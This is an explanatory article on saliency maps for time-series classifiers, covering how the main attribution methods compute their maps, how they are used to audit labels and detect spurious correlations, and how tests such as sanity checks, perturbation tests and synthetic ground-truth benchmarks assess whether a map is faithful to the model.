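# Using saliency maps to diagnose labels and spurious correlations in time series

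## Saliency maps on time series and what people want from them

A saliency map is a set of scores, one for each part of an input, meant to show how much each part contributed to a machine-learning model's output. The methods that compute these maps, called attribution methods, come from image recognition, where the parts are pixels and the map is usually shown as a coloured overlay on the picture. Researchers have since applied them to time series such as heart traces, accelerometer recordings and factory sensor readings. People hope to use the maps to understand what a model bases its output on, find recordings with wrong labels, and catch models that get the right answers for a bad reason. It is still an open question whether the maps can support any of these uses.

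A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at successive time steps. It has one or more channels, each a separate stream of numbers. A wrist accelerometer has three channels, one for each direction in space. At 100 readings per second, it records 1,000 time steps in ten seconds, or 3,000 numbers across the three channels.

Models mainly classify or segment such data. Classification gives one class to the whole series ("this heartbeat is abnormal"), while segmentation gives a class to every time step ("walking up to here, sitting from here on"). In both tasks, the saliency map has the same shape as the series, so the ten seconds of wrist movement have 3,000 scores. The scores are always for one chosen class, so the map for "walking" can differ from the map for "sitting" on the same recording.

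### How the main methods compute a map

The plain gradient is the oldest saliency method in common use. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so the size of a weight shows how much its input matters. A neural network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given input. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score $S$ with respect to each input, $\partial S/\partial x_i$, and they make up the gradient map. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the corresponding input value.

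Gradients understate an input's importance where the model's output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only input and the output has risen from 0 to 1.

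Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there". The method averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies by the distance:

$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 over the second. The average derivative is ½ and the distance is 2, so $x$ correctly gets a credit of ½ × 2 = 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

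A black image is a reasonable baseline for pictures, but *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (2021) points out that it's hard to define a value that carries no information for time series. All zeros is a common choice, even though zeros can carry information. For example, an accelerometer at rest registers gravity, so a raw trace of all zeros describes a sensor in free fall.

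GradCAM applies to convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters along the input. Each filter $k$ produces a feature map $A^k$, a record of how strongly it responded at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and then combine the maps:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

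The ReLU in GradCAM discards all evidence against the class. The map also has only the resolution of the layer it comes from, normally the last convolutional one, which is often much coarser than the input. Interpolating the map back to the full length of the time series is part of why GradCAM maps are smooth, and smoothness makes them look trustworthy.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) for images in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units feeding into it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, until the whole score has reached the inputs. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods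 for Deep Neural Networks* that a standard form of LRP equals gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU.

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP don't look inside the network at all. They alter the input and watch the output.

Occlusion is the simplest method. It covers one part of the input and takes the drop in the model's score as that part's importance. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) moved a grey square across a photograph of a dog with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

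*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches off many random combinations of parts of the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the saliency map. Switching off single time steps would take too long on most series, so users group neighbouring steps. In one published set-up for series of 150 steps, each group of three neighbouring steps shares a score.

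SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features (here, time steps or groups of them) as the players. If $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ the expected output when the model knows only the features in the subset $S$, then feature $i$ receives

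$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

This is the average change in the model's output when feature $i$ is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the length of the series, so Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets, using a regression much like LIME's.

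Integrated Gradients and SHAP each come with a proof that they are the only method satisfying a set of reasonable requirements. The requirements differ, and so do the attributions they produce. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while the Shapley approach gives each input half. They concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the uniqueness proofs for Integrated Gradients fix the kind of attribution and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

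None of these methods is new, but they are still relevant. *TIMING* (2025), which proposes a refinement of Integrated Gradients for time series, found that the original Integrated Gradients beat more recent methods made for such data, on metrics that the same paper introduced. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes one score per channel and time step as still the dominant form of explanation. It objects that time steps depend on one another and that separate scores cannot represent this dependence.

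### A worked example

Suppose a linear model computes a score for "machine fault" from four readings of a single sensor. The readings are 10, 2, 1 and 3. The weights are 0.5, 2, −1 and 0, so the score is 5 + 4 − 1 + 0 = 8.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Weight (the gradient) | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 5 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
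| Average reading in the training data | 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight times (reading − average) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Gradient times input gives the map 5, 4, −1, 0. Step 1 contributed most, step 3 counted against a fault, and step 4 contributed nothing. Setting step 1 to zero lowers the score from 8 to 3, so occlusion also gives that step a value of 5. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion all give the same map on a linear model, as long as the baseline is always zero.

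The plain gradient correctly ranks step 2 first, because a small change to that reading would move the score most. Gradient times input instead measures how much each reading contributes to the score of 8. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments. One returns far more per dollar, so the next dollar should go there, but the other may still account for most of the final capital because someone put a hundred times as much into it.

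The last row of the table is the SHAP map, which uses the average series as its baseline. Lundberg and Lee derive a simple formula for it when the model is linear and the features are independent. Step 1 drops from the highest score to zero because this sensor always reads 10 at that step. Step 3 changes sign because its reading of 1 is unusually low and its weight is negative, so it counts in favour of a fault compared with the average series.

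So the same model and input yield three different maps, all computed correctly. A reader who doesn't know a map's baseline can't tell which of these questions it answers. The problem is worse in real networks, where inputs interact and the methods disagree even with the same baseline. Ancona and colleagues argue that this happens because one score per input is too little to describe how inputs act together.

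### Plausible and faithful maps

A map is plausible if it matches what a person expects to see, and faithful if it reflects what the model used. The distinction comes, in roughly these terms, from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warned against confusing the two and suggested that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that plausibility varies with a user's knowledge and biases, and that researchers can measure it by asking users. Nobody can observe a network's reasoning and compare the map with it, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains.

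With pictures, judging a saliency map by eye is often good enough. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME maps for the same photographs, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, and no comparison group looked at the photographs again without the maps, so the maps may not account for the whole change. Judging by eye depends on recognizing what the map highlights and knowing whether it is relevant. Here, everyone could see that the highlighted patch was snow and knew that snow is not part of a wolf.

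Accelerometer traces are harder for people to read than photographs. *Are Accelerometers for Activity Recognition a Dead-end?* (2020) calls such data nearly impossible to label unless someone secured the ground truth around the time of recording, from memory or from a visual source. For *CAPTURE-24* (2024), a large collection of wrist recordings from daily life, participants also wore a camera. Annotators labeled waking activities from the time-stamped images, not from the traces, and used sleep diaries for the nights. People who need a camera to tell that a trace shows someone washing dishes cannot check whether a model has highlighted the right half-second of it.

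One exception is the electrocardiogram, which a cardiologist can read. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) mentions highlighting waveforms in heart traces as a case where saliency can be useful in practice, but doubts that this extends to less readable signals, which even domain experts may struggle with. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) describes a much larger "interpretation gap" for series with many channels than for pictures. User studies could show how large the gap is for particular signals and experts, but *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), which covers a related kind of explanation, finds that most research has focused on algorithms rather than their intended users.

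People can misjudge saliency maps by eye on images too. Ancona and colleagues compared two maps for a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty space in the middle, which seems insightful because the hole is what makes the digit a zero. The occlusion map was scattered and less appealing. But when they erased pixels in the order each map ranked them, the occlusion map's ranking had the larger effect for about the first 20 pixels, and only after that did Integrated Gradients have the larger effect. They observe that people favour maps close to their own expectations, which puts methods that may better reflect what the network does at a disadvantage.

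This bias is a serious problem for an auditor, because a model that relies on a spurious cue should produce an implausible map. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) says that the implausible explanations are the really useful ones. That is too strong as a general rule, since many implausible maps are just noise. But anyone who picks an attribution method because its maps look sensible is less likely to find the problems they are looking for.

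### What each use asks of a map

The most familiar use of saliency maps is interpretation, which means learning what a model bases its predictions on. For example, *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* applied LRP to recordings of people walking to find out what distinguishes one person's gait from another's. Interpretation requires a faithful map and someone who can describe the highlighted stretch in words. Even then, the map shows only which part of the series matters, not whether it matters because of its height, slope, rhythm or timing.

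Label auditing requires more precision. If an annotator has marked seconds 4 to 9 of a recording as "tightening a screw" but the salient time steps stop at second 7, the label may run too long. An auditor can make such comparisons systematic by computing a localization score, which measures to what extent the salient time steps fall inside the labelled segment. For this to work, the map's timing must be accurate, which is a problem for methods that stretch a coarse map to full length. The model must also have learned the class properly despite any bad labels in its training data. Finally, the evidence the model uses must span the whole event. A model that recognises tightening by its first jolt could produce a map that stops early even when the label is correct.

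The last use is finding shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious when it links the target to a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. Such a feature is a spurious cue, and a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. Relevance depends on the task, not the data. Water in the background is a spurious cue for recognising waterbirds by their bodies but a legitimate one for classifying birds by habitat. In one of the survey's examples, a model that predicted product quality from sensor data in sheet-metal manufacturing prioritised production speed over the forces applied to the metal.

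A saliency map can expose a shortcut only if it is faithful to the model even when the model relies on something odd, and if the viewer knows enough about the process to see that it's odd. The cue must also be confined to part of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No patch of the picture can explain that label, because the sepia is everywhere. A faint hum running through a whole recording would pose the same problem.

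Label auditing and shortcut hunting also interfere with each other, since both look for saliency on the wrong time steps. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022), which proposed the localization score for time series, treats a low score as a possible sign of a spurious correlation and also as a way to pinpoint faulty labels. The map alone doesn't show whether the model or the label needs correcting.

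### False reassurance and false alarm

Alternatively, the model and the label may both be fine and the attribution method at fault. Löffler and colleagues compared nine methods on time series and found none that did well on every test. They concluded that users must consider a method's faithfulness before trusting it for interpretation, finding faulty labels or spotting spurious correlations. Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty of the subject.

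Without it, an auditor can make two kinds of error. One is false reassurance, where the auditor clears a model or label that has something wrong with it. If the sheet-metal model relies on production speed but the map highlights the force channels, an engineer who hoped to see those channels highlighted approves the model. Löffler and colleagues warn specifically that a map can be tidy and fall inside the labelled segment without reflecting the model's behaviour, and so hide the shortcut.

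A false alarm finds a fault where there is none. Suppose the model does rely on the forces, but the map highlights the speed channel. The engineer may discard a sound model or retrain it without a useful input. In label auditing, the same mistake leads someone to change a correct label, which adds an error to the data.

False reassurance is worse than a false alarm because it ends an investigation, while a false alarm tends to start one in which somebody may notice the mistake. But a method that produces many false alarms isn't safe either, because an auditor who investigates every odd-looking map will soon run out of time or patience. In both cases the map looks the same as it would if the method had worked, so showing that the method works takes evidence that doesn't depend on how the map looks.

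## Testing whether a map reflects the model

An auditor can test an attribution method on the model before relying on its maps. Löffler and colleagues suggest starting with the sanity check and the perturbation test, because a method that fails either one does not describe the model. Methods that pass both are then tested for inter-class sensitivity and robustness. Intra-class stability and the localization score come last, since both are meaningful only if the map is faithful to the model. A higher score is better on every test.

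### The sanity check

The sanity check replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and recomputes the map. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it for image models in 2018. A network with random weights can no longer classify, so its maps should differ from those of the trained network. If the maps hardly differ, they mostly reflect the input, such as the edges in a picture or perhaps the sharp peaks in a time series.

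Löffler and colleagues start at the output and randomize one more layer at a time until the whole network is random. After each layer they compare the new map with the original. Their measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps stretch by stretch and equals 1 when they are identical. For a model $m$ with $L$ layers and a dataset $D$ of $N$ series, the score is

$$S_{\text{sanity}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{X \in D}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathrm{SSIM}\big(M_m(X),\, M_{m_i}(X)\big)$$

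where $M_m(X)$ is the original map for the series $X$ and $M_{m_i}(X)$ is the map once the randomization has reached layer $i$. Suppose a network has four layers, and the similarity to the original map falls to 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and finally 0.2. The average is 0.55, so this series contributes −0.55. A map that never changes gets −1, and one that loses all resemblance at the first layer gets about 0.

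A related check is to retrain the model on shuffled labels, which should also change the map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls both checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task. Even a map of random numbers passes, because it is different every time.

The result can also depend on the similarity measure. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists SSIM and correlation as the usual choices for heat maps but allows any suitable measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested an image classifier that produces its own attribution map and got conflicting results from different measures. After full randomization, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, which looks like a clear failure. However, the rank correlation between image patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, close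 to the 0.10 expected by chance.

Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values. The maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the most important step in one is the least important in the other. GradCAM maps of time series are smooth and non-negative, so an auditor should compare the rankings as well as the raw values. Some methods fail the test on both comparisons. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three feed-forward layers of an image network and found that the maps from one variant of LRP kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals.

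### The perturbation test

A perturbation test replaces the readings the map marks as most important and measures how far the model's probability for the class falls. Löffler and colleagues use two variants, one replacing single points and the other replacing a connected subsequence.

The single-point variant, Temporal Importance, ranks all readings by their saliency. It replaces the top-ranked reading with the dataset's average value at that time step, then does the same with the next one, until it has replaced 20% of the readings. If $X'_l$ is the series after $l$ replacements, $L$ is the total number of replacements and $p_c$ is the model's probability for class $c$, the score is

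$$S_{\text{TI}} = -\frac{1}{N L}\sum_{X \in D}\sum_{l=0}^{L} p_c(X'_l)$$

This score is in effect the negative of the average probability over the successive replacements. If a few replacements in the order of one map's ranking lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, and the same number in the order of another's lower it only to 0.8, the first ranking gets the higher score.

The other variant, Temporal Sub-sequences, finds the reading with the highest saliency and replaces a connected stretch around it with average values. If $X'$ is the altered series, the score is simply the mean drop in probability:

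$$S_{\text{TS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{X \in D}\big[p_c(X) - p_c(X')\big]$$

The subsequence test replaces a whole stretch of readings, rather than single points, because neighbouring readings carry much the same information. If only the peak of a smooth bump is removed, the remaining readings still show that there was a bump. But a single stretch misses evidence that lies in several places. Each variant also favours methods whose maps resemble its own way of altering the data, so a map with one broad highlight has an advantage on the subsequence test. Löffler and colleagues recommend the single-point variant when in doubt. With both variants, the altered series may no longer look like anything the model was trained on, and filling in average values only reduces this risk.

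The result applies to one trained model, not to the attribution method in general. Löffler and colleagues retrained a convolutional network on three datasets with different kinds of regularization, which are techniques against overfitting. A little dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave better single-point scores than penalties on large weights. One such penalty improved the subsequence scores on two of the datasets. On one dataset, the models' accuracy differed by less than 1%, but the measured faithfulness of their maps differed clearly. The researchers averaged only two training runs per setting, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere, but an auditor who retrains a model still has to test the method again.

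### Sensitivity, robustness and stability

Inter-class sensitivity compares two maps of the same series, one for the class with the highest predicted probability and one for the class with the lowest:

$$S_{\text{sens}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{X \in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(M^{c_{\max}}(X),\, M^{c_{\min}}(X)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. If the maps for "walking" and "sleeping" highlight the same half-second of a wrist recording, they reveal little about why the model chose one class over the other. The method may be insensitive to the class, or the model may never have learned to tell the classes apart, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

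Robustness measures how far the map moves when someone adds a little noise to the series. The test draws many noisy copies $\hat X$ within a distance $a$ of the original and takes the largest change:

$$S_{\text{rob}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{X \in D}\ \max_{\|\hat X - X\| \le a}\big\|M(\hat X) - M(X)\big\|$$

A low score counts against the method only if the model's output stays steady under the same noise, because a faithful map should change when the noise changes what the model does.

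Intra-class stability measures how similar the maps are for different series of the same class. Two series, such as two heartbeats, rarely line up exactly, so the test uses dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses time to align two sequences before measuring the distance between them. The score is the negative of the average distance between pairs of maps, so higher scores mean more similar maps. The test assumes that the relevant events occur in the same order in every series, which isn't true of all data, so scores from different datasets are not comparable.

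Useless maps can do very well on any one of these scores. A method that returned the same map for every series would be perfectly robust and stable, and only the sanity check and the sensitivity score would reveal the problem. Maps of random numbers pass the sanity check but have no robustness. Löffler and colleagues found no strong correlation between any two of their scores across their experiments, so a good result on one doesn't make the others unnecessary.

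### How nine methods scored

Löffler and colleagues ran 729 experiments, including those on regularization and segmentation. For classification, they tested nine methods on six public datasets, using two convolutional architectures, a fully convolutional network and a temporal convolutional network (TCN). Six of the methods are the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, GradCAM, LRP, LIME and Kernel SHAP. The other three are SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input; guided backpropagation, which makes the maps look cleaner by discarding negative signals as they pass back through the network; and guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM.

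None of the nine methods did well on every measure. The table gives the results the paper highlights, averaged over datasets and architectures. The perturbation column is for the single-point variant, and a dash means the paper highlights no result.

| Method | Sanity check | Perturbation test | Sensitivity | Robustness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | high | average | – | low | – |
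| Integrated Gradients | high | below average | low | – | high |
| SmoothGrad | – | average | – | low | low |
| Guided backpropagation | low | average | low | – | – |
| GradCAM | – | above average | highest | fairly high | – |
| Guided GradCAM | low | above average | – | fairly high | high |
| LRP | low | average | – | fairly high | – |
| LIME | high | average | – | low | low |
| Kernel SHAP | high | average | – | fairly high | low |

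Guided GradCAM shows why the order of the tests matters. Its maps change too little when the network's weights are randomized, but they are stable, fairly robust and above average on the perturbation test, so someone who tested stability first would probably have picked it. Löffler and colleagues attribute this stability to the maps' low resolution.

The best methods differed between the two perturbation tests. GradCAM and guided GradCAM did best on the single-point test but comparatively badly on the subsequence test. Partly because scores were generally higher on the single-point test, Löffler and colleagues conclude that methods find individual readings better than longer patterns. That comparison is weak, since one formula averages probabilities and the other takes a difference. Their other explanation, that the evidence in many of these datasets isn't in one connected stretch, seems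 more likely.

The dataset affected the scores far more than the choice between the two architectures did. NATOPS, which has many channels, was the hardest to explain. The models' test accuracy also varied, from 67% on one dataset to 96% on another. Someone with a new kind of sensor therefore can't assume that a method from the table will behave the same way on their data. The tests can also be slow to run, and one robustness test reached its time limit of 12 days.

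### Choosing a method for one dataset

Löffler and colleagues apply their procedure to a TCN trained on FordB, a collection of engine-noise recordings. The network reached 79% accuracy. Guided backpropagation, guided GradCAM and LRP fail the sanity check, and Kernel SHAP does poorly on the perturbation test. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and LIME rank highest and go on to the next stage, where Integrated Gradients is dropped for its lower sensitivity, leaving the gradient and LIME.

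There are two reasons to doubt this choice. Across the study, the gradient and LIME were among the least robust methods, and robustness is supposed to be considered at the same stage as sensitivity. A method can also rank first even when all the methods compared are bad.

A map of random numbers, put through the same tests, passed the sanity check as expected, but it also scored 0.57 on the single-point perturbation test, which the paper describes as relatively high. The test's formula gives only negative values, so the 0.57 must be on a converted scale. The random map probably scored this well because replacing a fifth of the readings in a series disturbs the model wherever those readings are. If so, part of every method's score comes from the damage to the series, regardless of what the map shows.

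An auditor who accepted any map scoring above 0.5 would have accepted a random one, made without reference to the model. Auditors can avoid this by testing a random map on the same model and data as the real candidates, and accepting only methods that clearly beat it. Löffler and colleagues recommend comparing scores with a random baseline, but their guidelines are for ranking methods and don't include a pass mark. They leave the problem of the random map's high scores to future work.

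### Data where the right answer is known

None of the tests so far compares a map with a correct one. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, made that possible by generating 70 datasets in which they knew where the signal was. A typical series had 50 channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. They filled the cells with noise or another artificial process and then, in most of the datasets, added 1 to a chosen set of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The classes differed only in those cells, which formed a large block in some datasets and covered a few time steps or channels in others.

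They then trained four kinds of network, including a TCN, a Transformer and an LSTM (a recurrent network, which processes the series step by step), and applied ten attribution methods. The results they report come from models with more than 95% accuracy, so the models had evidently found the signal. They measured the maps by precision and recall, weighted by saliency:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{\text{TP}} R}{\sum_{\text{TP}} R + \sum_{\text{FP}} R} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{TP}} R}{\sum_{\text{TP}} R + \sum_{\text{FN}} R}$$

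$R$ is the saliency of a cell. TP are informative cells that the map marks, FP are noise cells that it marks, and FN are informative cells that it leaves out.

The maps often highlighted the right time steps but marked nearly every channel in them. If 10 of the 50 channels carry the signal at some time step and the map marks all 50 equally, recall for that step is perfect but precision is 0.2. On a factory machine, such a map could show an engineer when something relevant happened but not which sensor registered it. A model that relies on production speed and one that relies on the forces in the metal could then get the same map.

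A faithful map can still have low recall, because a model may not need every informative cell. If a block contains hundreds of cells with the same signal, a network can reach 95% accuracy with only some of them. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge this. It explains the low precision less easily, because the extra channels contained nothing that could help separate the classes.

They also ran a perturbation test. Because they had generated the noise themselves, they could replace a marked cell with a fresh draw from the same process and keep the altered series similar to the rest of the data, an advantage real data can't offer. A steep drop in accuracy did not mean the map was correct. In most cases, the methods with the steepest drops had the lowest precision and recall. A map can include a few decisive cells and be wrong about most of the others, and replacing the marked cells will still sharply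 lower the model's accuracy.

The problem seems to come from data having both a time dimension and multiple channels. When Ismail and colleagues gave the same data to an image network, or joined all the channels end to end into one, the maps became much more accurate. They don't know the exact mechanism, and they warn against treating time series as images in general, because the models often perform worse. The finding suggests that this failure is less of a concern for single-channel signals.

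### Two-step rescaling

Since many maps got the time right and the channel wrong, Ismail and colleagues proposed handling the two separately. Their procedure, Temporal Saliency Rescaling, works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the ordinary map. Then set all channels at one time step $t$ to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. The sum, $\Delta_t$, is the relevance of that time step. Repeat this for every time step.
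2. For each time step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, set one channel $i$ at a time to zero and again add up the changes in the map. This gives the relevance of the channel, $\Delta_i$.
3. The new score for channel $i$ at time $t$ is the product $\Delta_i \times \Delta_t$. Channels at time steps below the threshold get zero.

For a TCN on a dataset with a moving block of informative cells, rescaling raised the plain gradient's area under the precision–recall curve from 0.225 to 0.335, where 1 would be perfect. With the block fixed in the middle, the area rose from 0.331 to 0.399. In both cases the rescaled gradient beat the other methods in the comparison, but a map that scores 0.4 is still far from reliable. Rescaling didn't help SmoothGrad.

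It also takes a lot of computation. For a series with 50 time steps and 50 channels, it needs about 1,300 maps instead of one if half the time steps exceed the threshold. A faster version scores each time step and each channel only once and needs about 100 maps.

Rescaling is still in use. For example, *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025), a paper on lung ventilation, describes it as a way to adapt Integrated Gradients to time series. But rescaling measures changes in the map, not in the model's output, so it can't fix a method whose maps barely depend on the model. The rescaled method also needs its own sanity check and perturbation test, because it is a new method.

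### Do overlapping windows agree?

Models usually receive long recordings as overlapping windows, so the same second of data appears in several maps. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) tested whether these maps agree. They placed each real series at the beginning, middle or end of a longer frame, filled the rest with noise, and compared how the maps ranked the cells of the real series. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

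On a power demand dataset, agreement ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 for an LSTM, depending on the method, and from 0.06 to 0.48 for a TCN. For a Transformer it was practically zero, so its map of an event could rank the readings in a completely different order if the window started a little earlier.

The high agreement for LSTMs doesn't show that their maps reflect the model either. Ismail and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy was almost the same for LSTM maps as for random ones. Balestra and colleagues noticed that the latest time steps tended to get the most saliency, and a map that always favours later steps would rank the readings in the same order wherever the series sits. Agreement between windows is therefore useful mainly for rejecting methods.

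Balestra and colleagues also require that swapping two channels swaps their saliency, and they report problems with this too. The requirement makes sense only for a model that treats its channels alike. A network trained with temperature in one channel and pressure in another should respond differently when the two are swapped, and a faithful map should show that difference.

### Known-answer tests in 2025 and 2026

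Newer tests have generally confirmed the findings of Ismail and colleagues (2020) and Löffler and colleagues (2022), but they show more clearly how much the results depend on the data and on what counts as the right answer.

Planting a known pattern is now a routine technique. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) used it, and so did *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), with precision and recall scores like those of 2020. Baer (2026) offers free software for it, called *xaitimesynth*. The user chooses a background, such as noise or a random walk, and a pattern for each class, such as a single pulse or a burst of oscillation. The program adds the two and records where the pattern is. It can then calculate, for example, what fraction of the total saliency falls inside the pattern.

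Baer points out that all such tests assume the model uses the planted pattern. An accurate model presumably does if nothing else separates the classes. But adding a pulse to one class may also change the average or spread of the whole series, and a model could use that instead. A faithful map would then score badly. Auditors who build their own test data should therefore check that the classes differ only in the planted pattern.

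Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, compared eight attribution methods with a random map on four artificial datasets, using the area under the precision–recall curve. On the dataset with a short, isolated signal, the random map scored 0.199. The plain gradient (0.148) and gradient times input (0.165) did worse than chance, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.256. On another dataset, which contained misleading distractors, Integrated Gradients scored 0.734 against 0.392 for the random map, and the plain gradient also beat chance. Their own model, which builds its prediction as a sum over segments, scored highest on all four datasets, so an independent replication would be useful. That concern applies less to the poor results of the simple gradients, because other standard methods did much better on the same data.

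In these tests, the right answer is the place in the data where someone put the signal. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, derived the right answer from the model instead. They started with artificial pictures of birds and turned each outline into a time series by recording the distance from the centre to each point along the edge. To find out how much a wing mattered to the model, they removed the wing from the picture, converted the new outline, and measured how the model's output changed.

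The best method was RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of the input and records the effect on the output. Its similarity to the true map was 0.52 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for LIME and only 0.007 for Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suspect that this and a small set of background series explain its failure. Its score is therefore better evidence about that set-up than about Shapley values. RISE may also have had an advantage, since both it and the true map are produced by removing parts of the input and measuring the effect on the output. The classifier was poor, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the true map describes whatever the model does. That is correct in principle, but the methods could still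 rank differently on a good model.

Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, considered only Shapley values, which they could calculate exactly or almost exactly on five artificial datasets. They measured each method's error as 1 minus the correlation between its scores and these values, so 0 is perfect. On data resembling a walking skeleton, one method had an error of 0.87 when it scored windows of time and 0.22 when it scored joints. Walking is repetitive, so the windows contain much the same information and are hard to tell apart. Papillon and colleagues conclude that how the input is grouped matters more than which values replace its hidden parts. But on the same data, a simpler method that replaced hidden parts with values from other sequences had an error of 0.16 with both groupings, so their conclusion doesn't hold for every method.

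Papillon and colleagues also found that the same maps can be perfect or clearly wrong depending on how the exact Shapley values are defined. One method had an error of 0.00 when hidden readings were replaced with their overall average in the exact calculation, but 0.25 when they were replaced with the values expected given the visible readings. Both definitions are legitimate, so an auditor has to choose one before grading any maps. No exact answer exists for real recordings of patients walking, so the researchers had to rely on two standard perturbation tests, and a different method scored best on each.

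## How the tests themselves can mislead

Real recordings rarely come with a correct map to compare against, so an auditor has to rely mainly on perturbation tests. A map can score high or low on these tests for reasons other than how faithful it is. For example, the altered readings may make the model's predictions unreliable, or they may happen to look like one of its classes.

### Inputs the model has never seen

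A perturbation test must replace the readings it removes, and the result may be a series that no sensor would produce. If the test sets scattered readings near the top of a smooth wave to zero, the trace gets sharp downward spikes. A network whose filters respond to sharp edges may change its output because of the spikes, even if it never used the original readings. Such damage may help explain why a random map did so well in the tests by Löffler and colleagues.

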